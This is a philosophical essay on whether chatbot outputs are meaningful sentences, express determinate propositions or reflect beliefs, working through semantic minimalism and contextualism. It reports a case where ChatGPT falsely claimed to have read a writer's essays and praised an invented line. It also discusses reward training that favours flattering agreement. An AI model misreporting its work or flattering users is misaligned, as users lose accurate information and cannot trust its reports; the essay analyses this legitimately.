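# Whether Language Model Outputs Have Determinate Propositional Content and Express Beliefs

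## The steps from a string of text to a belief

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text piece by piece, using patterns extracted from an enormous collection of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. If a user asks one of them for the capital of Spain, it will answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Most users take this sentence as they would if a colleague had said it, both as a true statement and as a sign of what the chatbot thinks. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether users are right to do so. Some deny that the sentence means anything, a few think the chatbot has a full mind, and many hold positions in between.

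Part of the disagreement comes from running several questions together. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, ask of the Madrid example whether the string of characters is an English sentence, whether it has its ordinary meaning and whether it expresses a true proposition. They set aside the harder matter of whether Claude itself means anything by it. Adding belief gives four questions about any output, the neutral word used here for a stretch of text from a language model:

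- Is the string a sentence of English?
- Does the sentence have its standing meaning, the meaning it has in English apart from any particular use?
- Does it express one proposition, a single definite thing that is true or false?
- Does it express a belief of the model?

Roughly, each question makes sense only if the answer to the one above it is yes. But that yes doesn't settle the next question without further argument.

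### The basic terms

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses on an occasion, and it is the thing that is true or false. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). Different people can believe, doubt or hope the same proposition, and the encyclopedia's entry on propositions includes this in its definition. Philosophers often model a proposition as a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be). The proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain is then the set of worlds in which Madrid is the capital of Spain, and it is true if the actual world belongs to that set.

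A sentence's standing meaning is different from the proposition it expresses. "I am hungry" has the same standing meaning whoever says it, but it expresses the proposition that John is hungry when John says it, and that Mary is hungry when Mary says it. Speaker meaning is what a person intends to communicate, which can go well beyond what the words mean. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*, someone at a party points to Bob and says "That guest is thirsty", meaning that the listener should offer Bob some champagne.

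The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case. A person who tells a flatmate "There is beer in the fridge" is making an assertion. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how models respond to people's expressions of belief, describes assertion as publicly committing oneself to the truth of a proposition. Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of believing that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey, which a person can do for years while hardly ever thinking about Trenton.

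### Where the steps come apart

The letters alone don't determine whether a string is a sentence. Stone and Stojnić imagine a wave that leaves marks in the sand in the shape of "Spain". Those marks are not a word in any language. A badly misspelt word, however, is still that word, and two words can share a spelling. The "racket" used in tennis came into English from Arabic through French, while the "racket" that means a din began as an imitation of noise. So whether a string is a word, and which word it is, must depend on how it came about. Many philosophers have appealed to the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić appeal to the process that selected the word and the history that links it to earlier uses, and they conclude that chatbots, unlike waves, do produce English.

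Even if the string is a sentence, on some views it is a further question whether its words keep their standing meaning. The philosopher Saul Kripke considered someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit a pet aardvark. He took this to be the old name with a new meaning. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark has a new name with an old spelling, and that a word always has its standing meaning, even when someone uses it by accident. If a person means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by mistake, "rats" still means rats, and a quiz master would rightly mark the answer wrong. On this account, if the string is a sentence, its words have their standing meaning, whereas on Kripke's a speaker's intention must also connect the words to that meaning.

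A sentence's standing meaning can still fall short of a proposition. Nobody can tell whether "Anna is ready" is true without knowing what she is supposed to be ready for, and "She is happy" may be about a cat on one occasion and a friend on the next. Minimalists hold that grammar and word meaning nearly always determine a proposition with very little help from context, but even they let context supply a referent for "she". Even a simple sentence like "Madrid is the capital of Spain" needs context to settle which Madrid is meant, since there are towns of that name in the United States, and what time the present tense refers to.

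A sentence can also express a clear proposition without expressing a belief. In "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street", the words "it is raining" have content, but the speaker leaves open whether it is raining. Reading aloud is an even clearer case. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pupil, Robin, who has to read out the sentence on her worksheet and add her own comment: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is unremarkable from Robin, but it would be absurd as a plain assertion, although both halves could be true together. The absurdity is known as Moore's paradox, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, and the usual explanation is that a person who asserts something represents herself as believing it. Robin does not represent herself as believing that the gate is closed, because she is only reading those words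 aloud.

A chatbot's output might be closer to Robin's reading than to an assertion. Scholars disagree about this. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes one camp that says models cannot perform genuine speech acts (acts performed in speaking, such as promising or asking) and a narrower view that they can make assertions but do little else. Even if models do make assertions, that would not show that they believe what they assert, because liars make assertions too.

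Honest speakers can also say something other than what they believe. In another of Stone and Stojnić's cases, a doctor points to Room 9, where he thinks Mary is, and tells the nurse that she should receive her medication in two hours. His watch reads four o'clock, but it stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The doctor believes that Mary should have her medication at six, but the nurse reasonably takes him to have said that Jane should have hers at seven.

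### One proposition, several candidates, or none

An output has determinate content if it expresses exactly one proposition. It can lack determinate content in two ways. It may have no content at all, like the marks in the sand, or grammar, word meaning and context may leave a few candidate propositions, with nothing to make any one of them the right one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give good examples of the latter. "A bat is stuck in the window" could express a proposition about a flying mammal or one about sports equipment. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall, is true if he is being compared with boys his age and false if he is being compared with human beings in general. They argue that which proposition a sentence expresses normally depends on the speaker's intention, that a model has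 no such intention, and that there is therefore no fact of the matter about what its output literally expresses. From this they conclude that the output is meaningless.

The ambiguity cases on their own support a weaker conclusion than that, which is that an output has no settled truth value when some of its candidate propositions are true and others are false. If the candidates are all true or all false, so is the output, however one reads it. For example, if no bat of either sort is stuck in the window, then "A bat is stuck in the window" is false, and a user can complain about it without first finding out which sort of bat was at issue, whereas marks in the sand can't be false at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue more generally that no expression has even a standing meaning without people's intentions and other attitudes behind it. If that argument succeeds against chatbots, it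 rules out the candidates as well.

### How a language model produces text

Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a code number. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that the tokenizer of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Splitting words keeps the vocabulary small, but the fragments need not be meaningful parts of words. The network therefore receives and produces sequences of code numbers, and we can ask whether these sequences amount to English words, as we can about strings of text.

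The network turns each code number into a vector, a long list of numbers that one can picture as a position in a space. In older systems a word had one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same position in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. Current models use attention, a mechanism that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from "class" to the vector for "it". During training, the vectors for "racket" when it occurs near "tennis" and "serve" move towards one region of the space, and those for "racket" when it occurs near "din" and "banging" move towards another. Stone and Stojnić take this separation as evidence that a model selects between two words that share a spelling.

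Training starts with a single task. Given the tokens so far, the network must assign a probability to every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a well-trained model gives "be" a high probability. In training, an automatic procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next in the human text, then adjusts the network's weights so that this token would have received a slightly higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so the penalty is largest when that probability was very low. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. The procedure never checks sentences against the facts about Spain, so if the weights come to favour "Madrid", that is because of what people wrote.

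Saying that a model only predicts tokens confuses the objective that shaped the model with a complete description of what it does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this mistake the redescription fallacy. The claim also leaves out the later training. Next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on human judgements of which of several responses is better. A common method is to fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgements and then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

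Those scores are assigned to texts, and Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees a consistent preference for texts that convey a particular proposition, since a reward model may simply favour certain words. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and says he thinks it is P. A chatbot trained to favour agreement might begin with "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because the "yes" sounds agreeable in both cases. Human raters often prefer accurate answers, so this stage can also push a model towards the truth, but how strongly it does so, relative to flattery and other influences, is an empirical question.

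The trained model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The program can always pick the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. With sampling, the same question may produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on one run, a differently worded answer on the next, and occasionally a wrong one. A single output is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief, even if models have them.

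### Calling an output false, a fabrication or a lie

People who make ordinary complaints about chatbots already assume answers to the four questions. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Stone and Stojnić discuss the conversation at length. The system had not retrieved her essays, but when she asked whether it was actually reading them, the reply was that it was, "every word", followed by praise for a line about Instagram that she had never written.

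Anyone who calls the assurance false grants that it is an English sentence with its usual meaning, and that "I" refers to ChatGPT and "them" to Guinzburg's essays. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of how models encode truth, similarly holds that a sentence must make sense and be unambiguous before anyone can judge its truthfulness. Ruling out ambiguity is slightly too strict, since an ambiguous sentence can still be judged false if it is false on every reading. But calling the assurance false does not require that ChatGPT believe anything or mean anything by it.

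Calling the Instagram line a fabrication assumes more, namely that the output presented the line as Guinzburg's own. A novelist who makes up a quotation has not fabricated it in the damaging sense, because nobody presents the quotation as fact. AI researchers usually call this kind of fabrication hallucination, and Stone and Stojnić note that anyone who faults a chatbot for it concedes that the chatbot's better outputs could refer to real sources and describe them correctly. The complaint treats the output as an assertion, or at least as text that functions as one in the conversation.

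Calling an output a lie implies that the model has beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, follows the standard definition, in which a liar states what he believes to be false and intends his audience to accept it as true. Honesty is therefore different from accuracy. A model that believed Barcelona was the capital of Spain, and said so, would be honest but inaccurate.

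Experimenters who study lying need something they can count, and their definitions can give belief a minor role. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines the probability of lying as 1 − P(truth | lying intent), where the "intent" comes from the experimenters' prompt, for example an instruction to act as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. The definition involves belief only through the condition that the model knows the true answer. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs could accept all the results of such an experiment and still deny that the model lied.

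In Guinzburg's case, the word would fit only if ChatGPT had something that amounted to a belief that it had not read the essays, and the screenshots cannot show that. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) looks for beliefs in a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Theories of belief differ on whether both are needed.

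## How grammar and word meaning could fix what a sentence says

Semantic minimalism offers the most direct way to get from a string of text to a proposition, because it gives context only a small role. Minimalists call the proposition they assign to a sentence its minimal content. If they are right, a user who knows English can work out what a chatbot's output says largely from its words and grammar, without first deciding whether the chatbot has a mind.

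Borg and Fisher (2021), in *Semantic content and utterance context*, place the view at one end of a spectrum. It grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell and the early Wittgenstein, who held that words and sentences themselves have stable meanings. The view at the other end, which grew out of the work of the later Wittgenstein and J. L. Austin, is that meaning depends on what speakers are doing with their words on a given occasion.

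### A derivation in five steps

Suppose a chatbot produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain" on 1 December 2026. A minimalist could derive its content as follows.

1. Choose the words. The letters "capital" spell a word for a seat of government and also a word for money to invest. "Madrid" could name the Spanish city or one of the American towns. Here the words are the ones for the seat of government and the Spanish city.
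2. Assign the structure. "Of Spain" goes with "capital", "the" goes with "capital of Spain", and the whole phrase "is the capital of Spain" goes with "Madrid": [Madrid [is [the [capital [of Spain]]]]]. Structure matters because the same six words also make "Spain is the capital of Madrid", which is false.
3. Give each word its standing meaning. "Madrid" stands for the city and "Spain" for the country. "Capital of" stands for a relation between a city and a country. "The" requires that exactly one thing fits the description that follows. "Is" joins the subject to the description and marks the present tense.
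4. Combine the meanings, working outwards from the innermost brackets. "Capital of Spain" is true of a thing x, in a possible world w at a time t, if x is a capital of Spain in w at t. Adding the rest gives a condition for the whole sentence, which is true in w at t if and only if Madrid is the one capital of Spain in w at t.
5. Fill in whatever the words require from context. In this sentence only the present tense requires anything, and it sets t to the time of the output.

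The result is the set of possible worlds in which Madrid is Spain's only capital on 1 December 2026. The actual world is in that set, so the output is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this way of building up content as the orthodox view in truth-conditional semantics, which explains meaning through the conditions under which sentences are true. Minimalists differ from others who use the method mainly in allowing less into the last step.

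Borg and Fisher know of nobody who thinks that vocabulary and grammar can fix what a sentence says entirely without context, and they describe three uses of context that nearly everyone accepts. The first is choosing between words with the same spelling, as in step 1. The second is recovering missing words. If a user asks for the capital of Spain and the reply is just "Madrid", the reader can fill in the rest of the sentence from the question. The third is interpreting words like "I", "here" and "you". When J. K. Rowling told Harvard's graduates in 2008 that she was "not going to stand here and tell you that failure is fun", nobody could have known what proposition the sentence expressed without knowing who was speaking, where, and to whom. In each case, a competent reader can tell from the words and their arrangement that something is missing, and roughly what sort of thing it is.

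### Character and content

The philosopher David Kaplan gave the standard account of words like "I". He distinguished a word's content, which is what it contributes to the proposition on an occasion, from its character, which is a rule that takes a context and returns a content. The character of "I" returns whoever is speaking in the context. For a whole sentence the rule looks like this:

character of "I am hungry": context → the proposition that the speaker in that context is hungry at the time of that context

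If John says "I am hungry" at noon on 23 November 2019, the rule returns the proposition that John is hungry then. That proposition is true in a world w if and only if John is hungry in w at that time, and John's utterance is true if he is hungry at that time in the actual world. If Mary says the same sentence at the same moment, the rule returns a proposition about Mary. "John is hungry" has a constant character (leaving tense aside) because it expresses a proposition about John whoever says it. So John's "I am hungry" and Mary's "John is hungry" can express the same proposition although the two sentences differ in meaning.

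This explains how someone who finds an unsigned, undated note with the words "I am hungry" can understand the words without knowing what proposition they express. The reader knows the character but not the context. It also explains why minimalists can accept that "I" is context-sensitive without conceding much. Seymour (2010) points out in *Speech act pluralism, minimal content and pragmemes* that the rule for "I" is the same in every context. The word's meaning specifies what to look for in the context.

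A rule like this can even pick out someone the writer has never heard of. Stone and Stojnić mention the "you" in a bank's form letter, which refers to whichever customer receives it, although nobody at the bank was thinking of that customer when they wrote the template. They also mention a billboard that tells passing motorists "Jesus loves you".

The reference of words such as "that" is harder to determine. On Kaplan's view, they refer to whatever the speaker intends, whereas the reference of words such as "I" follows automatically from plain facts about the context. A camera and a clock could record all the facts that determine what "I" refers to, but they wouldn't necessarily record which of six objects on a table a speaker meant by "that".

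### How short the list can be

The best-known minimalists, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, keep the list of context-sensitive words very short. The list, which they call the Basic Set, contains pronouns, "this" and "that", markers of tense, words such as "here", "now" and "actual", and perhaps a few nouns such as "enemy" and "foreigner". In *A Tall Tale*, they hold that once these words have their values, context does not further affect the proposition a sentence expresses. On their view, if the time is kept fixed, any utterance of "Rudolf is happy" is true if and only if Rudolf is happy. They find this almost too obvious to defend, but add that probably only a small minority of the philosophers who have thought about it agree.

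They offer tests for whether a word depends on context. One uses indirect reports. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't report this by saying "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" refers to Rich when he says it. Repeating a context-dependent word in a different context tends to make a report inaccurate. Another test combines separate statements into one. If "Yesterday John left" was true on one day and "Yesterday Bill left" was true on another, it doesn't follow that anyone can ever truly say "Yesterday John and Bill left".

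"Tall" behaves differently, because someone who hears "Rudolf is tall" in a conversation about giraffes can later report that the speaker said Rudolf is tall, even to people who don't know that Rudolf is a giraffe. And if people have called Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building tall in separate conversations, it seems fine to say that all three are tall. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that "tall" does not depend on context at all. Their opponents find this incredible, since "Osama bin Laden is tall" seems false in a discussion of NBA players and true in a discussion of Saudi Arabians.

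Their answer rests on a second doctrine, speech act pluralism, which holds that a speaker who utters one sentence asserts indefinitely many propositions, including the minimal content. The others depend on the audience, the surroundings and even the situation of the people who later report the remark. So a speaker may assert something false about bin Laden among basketball fans and something true among people discussing Saudis, though the sentence expresses the same proposition both times. The doctrine also has odd results. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary looks into the refrigerator and says "There are no beers". On this account she has asserted, among other things, that no beers exist, although she doesn't believe it and would deny having said it.

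Pluralism still leaves open what it is to be just plain tall. Cappelen and Lepore reply that this is a problem for metaphysicians, just as students of word meaning can say that "dance" stands for dancing without explaining what dancing is. When pressed, they make a few suggestions, such as that a thing is tall if it exceeds the average height of everything that has a height. They also argue that "tall for a giraffe" is no clearer than "tall", since one can measure a giraffe to the tip of its snout or to the hairs on its ears, with its neck stretched or not, and compare it with living giraffes, French giraffes or all possible giraffes. This is an effective reply to anyone who thinks that naming a comparison class makes the meaning fully clear. But it gives no positive reason to believe that Everest and Kobe Bryant share a single property of being tall, as the theory requires.

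### Three accounts of "Tipper is ready"

The disagreements among minimalists are clearest over sentences like "Tipper is ready". This sentence seems unfinished until one knows what Tipper is ready for, yet it contains no pronoun or demonstrative such as "that".

Cappelen and Lepore treat "Tipper is ready" like any other sentence, holding that it expresses the proposition that Tipper is ready and is true if and only if Tipper is ready. They grant that people can't judge whether it is true without more information, but they consider this a fact about psychology, from which nothing follows about whether readiness is a property. They say a theory of meaning doesn't have to provide a method for checking whether sentences are true.

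Emma Borg thinks the feeling of incompleteness has a better explanation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that "ready" always stands for a relation between someone and the thing they are ready for. When a speaker doesn't say what that thing is, the sentence's underlying structure supplies "something", so "Tipper is ready" expresses the proposition that Tipper is ready for something. That proposition is almost always true, so it is almost never worth stating. Borg thinks people hesitate over the sentence because they expect to hear what Tipper is ready for and learn next to nothing without it.

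Negation is a problem for this proposal. Seymour observes that "Tipper is not ready" would then mean that Tipper is ready for nothing at all, which is absurd in most situations. It could instead mean that there is something Tipper isn't ready for, but then "Tipper is ready" and "Tipper is not ready" would both be true of nearly everyone, and ordinary speakers clearly take them to conflict. Seymour suggests that "Tipper is ready" is short for "Tipper is ready for this", with a silent "this" that context has to fill in. This preserves the conflict, but it requires a longer list of context-sensitive sentences than Cappelen and Lepore would accept.

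Kent Bach rejects an assumption behind all these proposals, that a complete sentence must express a complete proposition once its context-sensitive words have their values. Bach (2006), in *The Excluded Middle*, compares "ready" with "hungry". Art can be hungry without being hungry for anything in particular, but he can't be ready without being ready for something or ready to do something. So "Art is hungry" expresses a proposition, whereas "Art is ready" yields only what Bach calls a propositional radical, an assembly of meanings with at least one part missing. A radical is neither true nor false. A speaker who utters "Art is ready" must mean something more complete, for instance that Art is ready to eat dinner, but the extra part belongs to what the speaker means and not to what the sentence says.

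Bach is stricter than the other two in one respect. In an earlier paper, *You don't say?* (2001), he argues that what someone says must be a projection of the sentence's syntax, so that hearers have a purely linguistic starting point for inferring what the speaker wants to convey. Every part of what is said must correspond to some element of the sentence. If those elements don't add up to a proposition, what is said isn't a proposition either.

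Bach has a good reply to the claim that "'Art is ready' is true if and only if Art is ready" supplies a truth condition. If the sentence is incomplete, it is just as incomplete on the right-hand side, so Cappelen and Lepore are assuming what they need to prove. They suspect that if "Art is ready" is incomplete because we can ask what he is ready for, then so are sentences like "John went to the gym", since we can ask whether he went inside and what he did there. Bach answers that we can always ask for more detail, but a sentence is incomplete only if it has no truth value until someone answers. He admits that it is often difficult to tell which sentences are like this. This is a real weakness, because without a criterion nobody can say how many ordinary sentences yield only propositional radicals. But difficult cases don't show that there is no difference between "ready" and "hungry".

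It is doubtful whether Bach is still a minimalist. He calls himself a more radical one, but Borg and Fisher classify him with the contextualists. They also report that Cappelen and Lepore, in a reply to Bach, avoided committing to the principle that every sentence expresses a proposition, though they still held that many sentences their opponents consider incomplete express complete propositions.

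Borg also disagrees with Cappelen and Lepore about how a hearer can work out the minimal content, and this difference matters more for chatbots. Borg requires that the hearer be able to deduce it from the sentence and a few objective facts about its context, without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Cappelen and Lepore allow reasoning about the speaker to play a part. Borg also includes in the Basic Set whatever expressions the vocabulary and grammar of the language mark as context-sensitive, rather than starting from a fixed list as they do, so linguists might discover a few more members.

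### Arguments for minimal content

The first argument uses indirect reports to test more than single words. Suppose Mary says "Anna is ready" twice, once about climbing the Eiger and once about taking a logic exam. It seems true to report that Mary said both times that Anna is ready. If context had supplied a different proposition each time, it is hard to see how one report could be true of both utterances.

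The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply from critics, who analyze the report as meaning that on each occasion Mary said Anna was ready for whatever was then at issue. It also raises the case of a reporter who wrongly thinks Mary was talking about a night out with friends. Minimalists must say that the report is still true, which their opponents doubt. Bach objects more simply that the words "that Anna is ready" could just as well report a propositional radical, since a radical also stays the same from one conversation to the next. The reports are therefore evidence that something stays constant, but they leave open whether it is a proposition.

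A second argument is about learning. English speakers know a finite number of words and ways to combine them, yet they understand an unlimited range of sentences, most of which they have never encountered. This would be easy to explain if the meaning of a sentence followed by rule from its words and structure, but much harder if context could reshape any word in ways that follow no rule. Minimalists add that people seem to grasp literal meaning quickly and involuntarily, even when they know little about the speaker, as one would expect if a specialised part of the mind processed it.

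Learnability strongly supports some rule-governed layer of meaning, but it gives weaker support to minimal propositions in particular, because Bach's radicals are also built from words and syntax and would be equally learnable. Many contextualists also accept such a layer and claim only that it usually falls short of what a speaker says.

The third argument starts from how little people often know about each other. Speakers misjudge what their audience believes, what it remembers of earlier conversations and what it can see. Writers often don't know who will read their work. Cappelen and Lepore argue that in these conditions people need a shared fallback content that anyone who knows the language can recover, even if they are wrong about everything else. A reader who has only the sentence "Osama bin Laden is tall" may not know what standard of height the writer had in mind, but does know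 that the sentence is about bin Laden and his tallness, and can rule out unrelated topics such as Sweden or pig ears.

They also turn the argument against contextualists. If what someone says depends on everything the speaker and hearer know about each other, neither can be sure what was said, because neither has full access to those facts. That point has some force, but "bin Laden and his tallness" is only a topic, and a radical contextualist would arrive at the same one. The argument needs a case in which people who share no context rely on a fallback that is true or false, and Borg's work suggests where to look for one. She holds that speakers are strictly liable for minimal content. Someone who tells a customer "This contains no nuts", when it does, can't escape liability by saying he meant something else.

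### What this would mean for outputs

Chatbots and their users share little context. They don't share physical surroundings, and users copy outputs into emails and documents, where other people read them without the original conversation. If minimal content serves as a fallback between human strangers, it could serve as one here too. It would also give outputs a content that doesn't depend on a speaker's mind, at least for sentences that need only the five steps above. None of those steps depends on whether the chatbot understood "Madrid is the capital of Spain" or wanted anyone to believe it.

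Stone and Stojnić defend this sort of independence with a thought experiment about three chatbots that produce identical conversations. Fast human workers write the first chatbot's replies, the second mindlessly stitches together passages from a collection of texts, and the third is an ordinary language model. The user's experience is the same in all three cases, and they argue that the meaning of the words is too. They compare outputs with the moves of a chess program, which count as moves in chess although the program does not intend to follow the rules. Unlike minimalists, they think context-sensitivity is everywhere in language, but they argue that conventions of discourse resolve it without the speaker's intentions.

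Among the minimalists, Cappelen has written about language models at length, but he hasn't used them to show that content doesn't require a mind. He and Josh Dever defend what they call the whole hog thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans, that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić criticise this thesis. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on how models' internal states could be about the world, lists Borg among recent contributors to the debate on meaning in language models. *A Tall Tale* and *The Excluded Middle* are about human speakers, so applying them to model outputs extends what Cappelen, Lepore and Bach argued there.

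The three versions give different results when extended this way. Suppose a chatbot edits an essay and outputs "Your essay is ready". For Cappelen and Lepore, this is true if the essay is ready, whatever that amounts to. On Borg's account, it is true if the essay is ready for something, even if only for another round of editing. On Bach's account, the sentence expresses only part of a proposition, which is neither true nor false. A human speaker would normally complete it by meaning something more specific, but if the chatbot means nothing, it stays incomplete. So on Bach's theory, a mindless chatbot's output expresses a definite proposition only when the sentence's meaning is complete without such an addition.

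Even a complete minimal content may not be what a user cares about. Suppose a coding assistant reports "All tests pass". The minimal content is that every test there is passes, which is false if some unrelated program fails a test. The programmer wants to know whether the tests in her own project pass. Minimalists can say that she is interested in a further proposition. This answer works well for human speakers, who can assert the further proposition, but it leaves open what, if anything, supplies that proposition for a model's output. It also means that the minimal content may be a poor guide to what a model believes, if models believe anything.

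### What the derivation takes as given

The five steps start from words, but a chatbot produces a string of characters. Stone and Stojnić's example "He noticed a weird racket in the closet" could contain either of the two words spelt "racket". It also has two possible structures, because "in the closet" could describe either the racket or where he noticed it. The rules therefore allow four derivations. For a human speaker, the usual answer is that the right derivation starts from the words and structure the speaker intended. Minimalists need an equivalent way to select the derivation for a chatbot's output, and their rules for combining meanings don't provide one.

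Step 3 assumes that the words already have their standing meanings. Minimalists take these meanings as given and calculate what the sentence says from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that even standing meanings depend on people's intentions and attitudes, so they could accept every later step of the calculation and still deny that it applies to a chatbot.

Some words need a value from context. "I" refers to the speaker, but the speaker of an output could be the trained model, the chatbot product built on it, or the company that runs it. Sometimes the choice doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. In Guinzburg's conversation, "I am actually reading them" was false of all three. But "I was released this year" could be true of the latest model and false of a product that has existed since 2022.

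"Now" and the present tense are easier, because a computer can record when it produced a text. The rule also covers a common kind of error. If a model's training text is two years old and its output names a prime minister who has since left office, the output is a false statement about the present, not a true one about the earlier date.

There is no similar record to consult for the word "that". When Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, its reply began by thanking her "for sharing that". Readers naturally take "that" to refer to the essay, which ChatGPT had not opened, but it could also refer to the link. If reference here requires an intention, Borg's version can't fix what "that" refers to, even for human speakers, because it keeps intentions out of minimal content. Cappelen and Lepore can appeal to the speaker's state of mind, but then this output has complete content only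 if the chatbot has the relevant state of mind.

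## Why contextualists say the sentence leaves the proposition open

Minimalists think context contributes to a proposition only through words such as "I" or "that", whereas contextualists think it contributes in nearly every sentence. In their view, someone who knows the words of a sentence, how they fit together and what the pronouns refer to will usually still not know which proposition a speaker has expressed. If that is true of people's sentences, it is presumably true of chatbots' outputs too, and the five-step derivation would usually fail to reach a proposition.

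### Saturation and modulation

François Recanati distinguishes two ways in which context contributes to what a sentence says. In saturation, context fills a slot that the grammar or the meaning of a word provides. "That is nice" has a slot for whatever "that" refers to, and the sentence has no content that could be true or false until the slot is filled. In modulation, context adjusts a meaning without there being a slot to fill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Recanati's example "The ATM swallowed my credit card". A cash machine can't literally swallow, so hearers stretch "swallowed" to cover what the machine did. No word in the sentence requires this adjustment, and without it the sentence would still have a literal content, though a false one.

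Modulation can also narrow a meaning or replace it. A logic professor who says "All the students got an A" is talking about her own class, and a waiter who says "The ham sandwich left without paying" is talking about a customer. The traditional view, which owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice, allows such changes in meaning only in what speakers convey indirectly. Recanati thinks modulation helps determine what they say. On his account, the professor's statement is true if everyone in her class got an A, regardless of how other students did.

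The linguist Robyn Carston holds a similar view. She calls what a speaker explicitly communicates the "explicature", and hearers reach it by developing the incomplete meaning that words and grammar supply. If Anna's sister says "Anna has nothing to wear", the explicature might be that Anna has nothing suitable for tonight's wedding, and the sister may also be hinting that Anna would like to borrow a dress. Carston thinks hearers work out the explicature and the hint by the same kind of reasoning, accepting the least effortful interpretation that is relevant enough. Recanati thinks the two involve different kinds of mental process, but he and Carston agree that words and grammar very often supply only a schema for a proposition.

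### Travis on occasions of use

Seymour calls Carston and Recanati moderates because they accept that individual words generally have conventional meanings apart from any use. Charles Travis is more radical. In *Meaning's Role in Truth* (1996), he accepts that the English words "is round" always serve to speak of being round, but denies that their meaning settles what a ball must be like to count as round. The encyclopedia attributes to him the view that there are no conventional meanings, which doesn't fit what he writes there.

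Travis's example is a squash ball that has just hit the wall and is briefly egg-shaped. Pia and Jones want to know what shape squash balls take on the rebound. Pia says "The ball is round", and she is wrong. Fiona has never seen squash and can make out only a blur, so she asks what shape the ball is. Alf answers "The ball is round", and he is right, because a squash ball isn't like a small rugby ball. Travis thinks most English sentences are like this. Even when it is clear which objects they are about, they have truth conditions only when someone uses them on a particular occasion.

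Arithmetic may be an exception. In *Just What Is It That Makes Travis's Examples So Different, So Appealing?*, Hansen notes that Travis allows for one, and agrees with the philosopher Zoltán Szabó that "The number is even", said of four, is true on every occasion.

According to Travis, an occasion mainly adds a purpose. An oven at 140 °C is hot for someone about to take out a rack with bare hands, but not for someone baking pizza. Suppose Jones says "The oven is hot" while he and Pia are making pizza. Pia puts the pizza in, then finds out the temperature and considers herself misinformed. Travis thinks she is right to, because on that occasion the description should have been usable for baking pizza. So a statement's truth depends on how its words describe things, how things are, and the circumstances in which someone gave the description.

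Travis adds that the relevant purposes are normally those the words should serve in the circumstances. A speaker's special intentions matter only in exceptional cases, when she makes them plain. This makes his radical theory easy to extend to chatbots. If a kitchen assistant connected to the oven outputs "The oven is hot" during a conversation about pizza, the conversation might supply the standard for what counts as hot, whatever the assistant intends, if anything.

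### The painted leaves

Travis's best-known example is about a Japanese maple with russet leaves. Its owner, Pia, believes that leaves should be green, so she paints them and says "The leaves are green now", which is true. Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves to study their chemistry. Pia says that the leaves on her tree are green and offers them to him, but this time what she says is false.

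Hansen points out a flaw in this version. Pia says "now" only the first time, so the words are not quite the same. Later versions avoid the problem by replacing her first remark with a conversation with a photographer who needs green leaves for a picture. Pia says "The leaves are green" to the photographer, truly, and "The leaves are green" to the botanist, falsely. The argument from this version runs as follows:

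1. What Pia says to the photographer is true, and what she says to the botanist is false.
2. The leaves are in the same condition on both occasions.
3. If two things said about the same leaves in the same condition differ in truth value, they are different propositions. MacFarlane, in *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism*, gives grounds for rejecting this premise.
4. What Pia says on each occasion is the proposition her sentence expresses on that occasion. Cappelen and Lepore reject this premise.
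5. The words, their standing meanings, the structure of the sentence and whatever fills its slots are the same on both occasions. Indexicalists, who think that the sentence has hidden slots, reject this premise.

Therefore, standing meaning, structure and filled slots together do not fix which proposition the sentence expresses.

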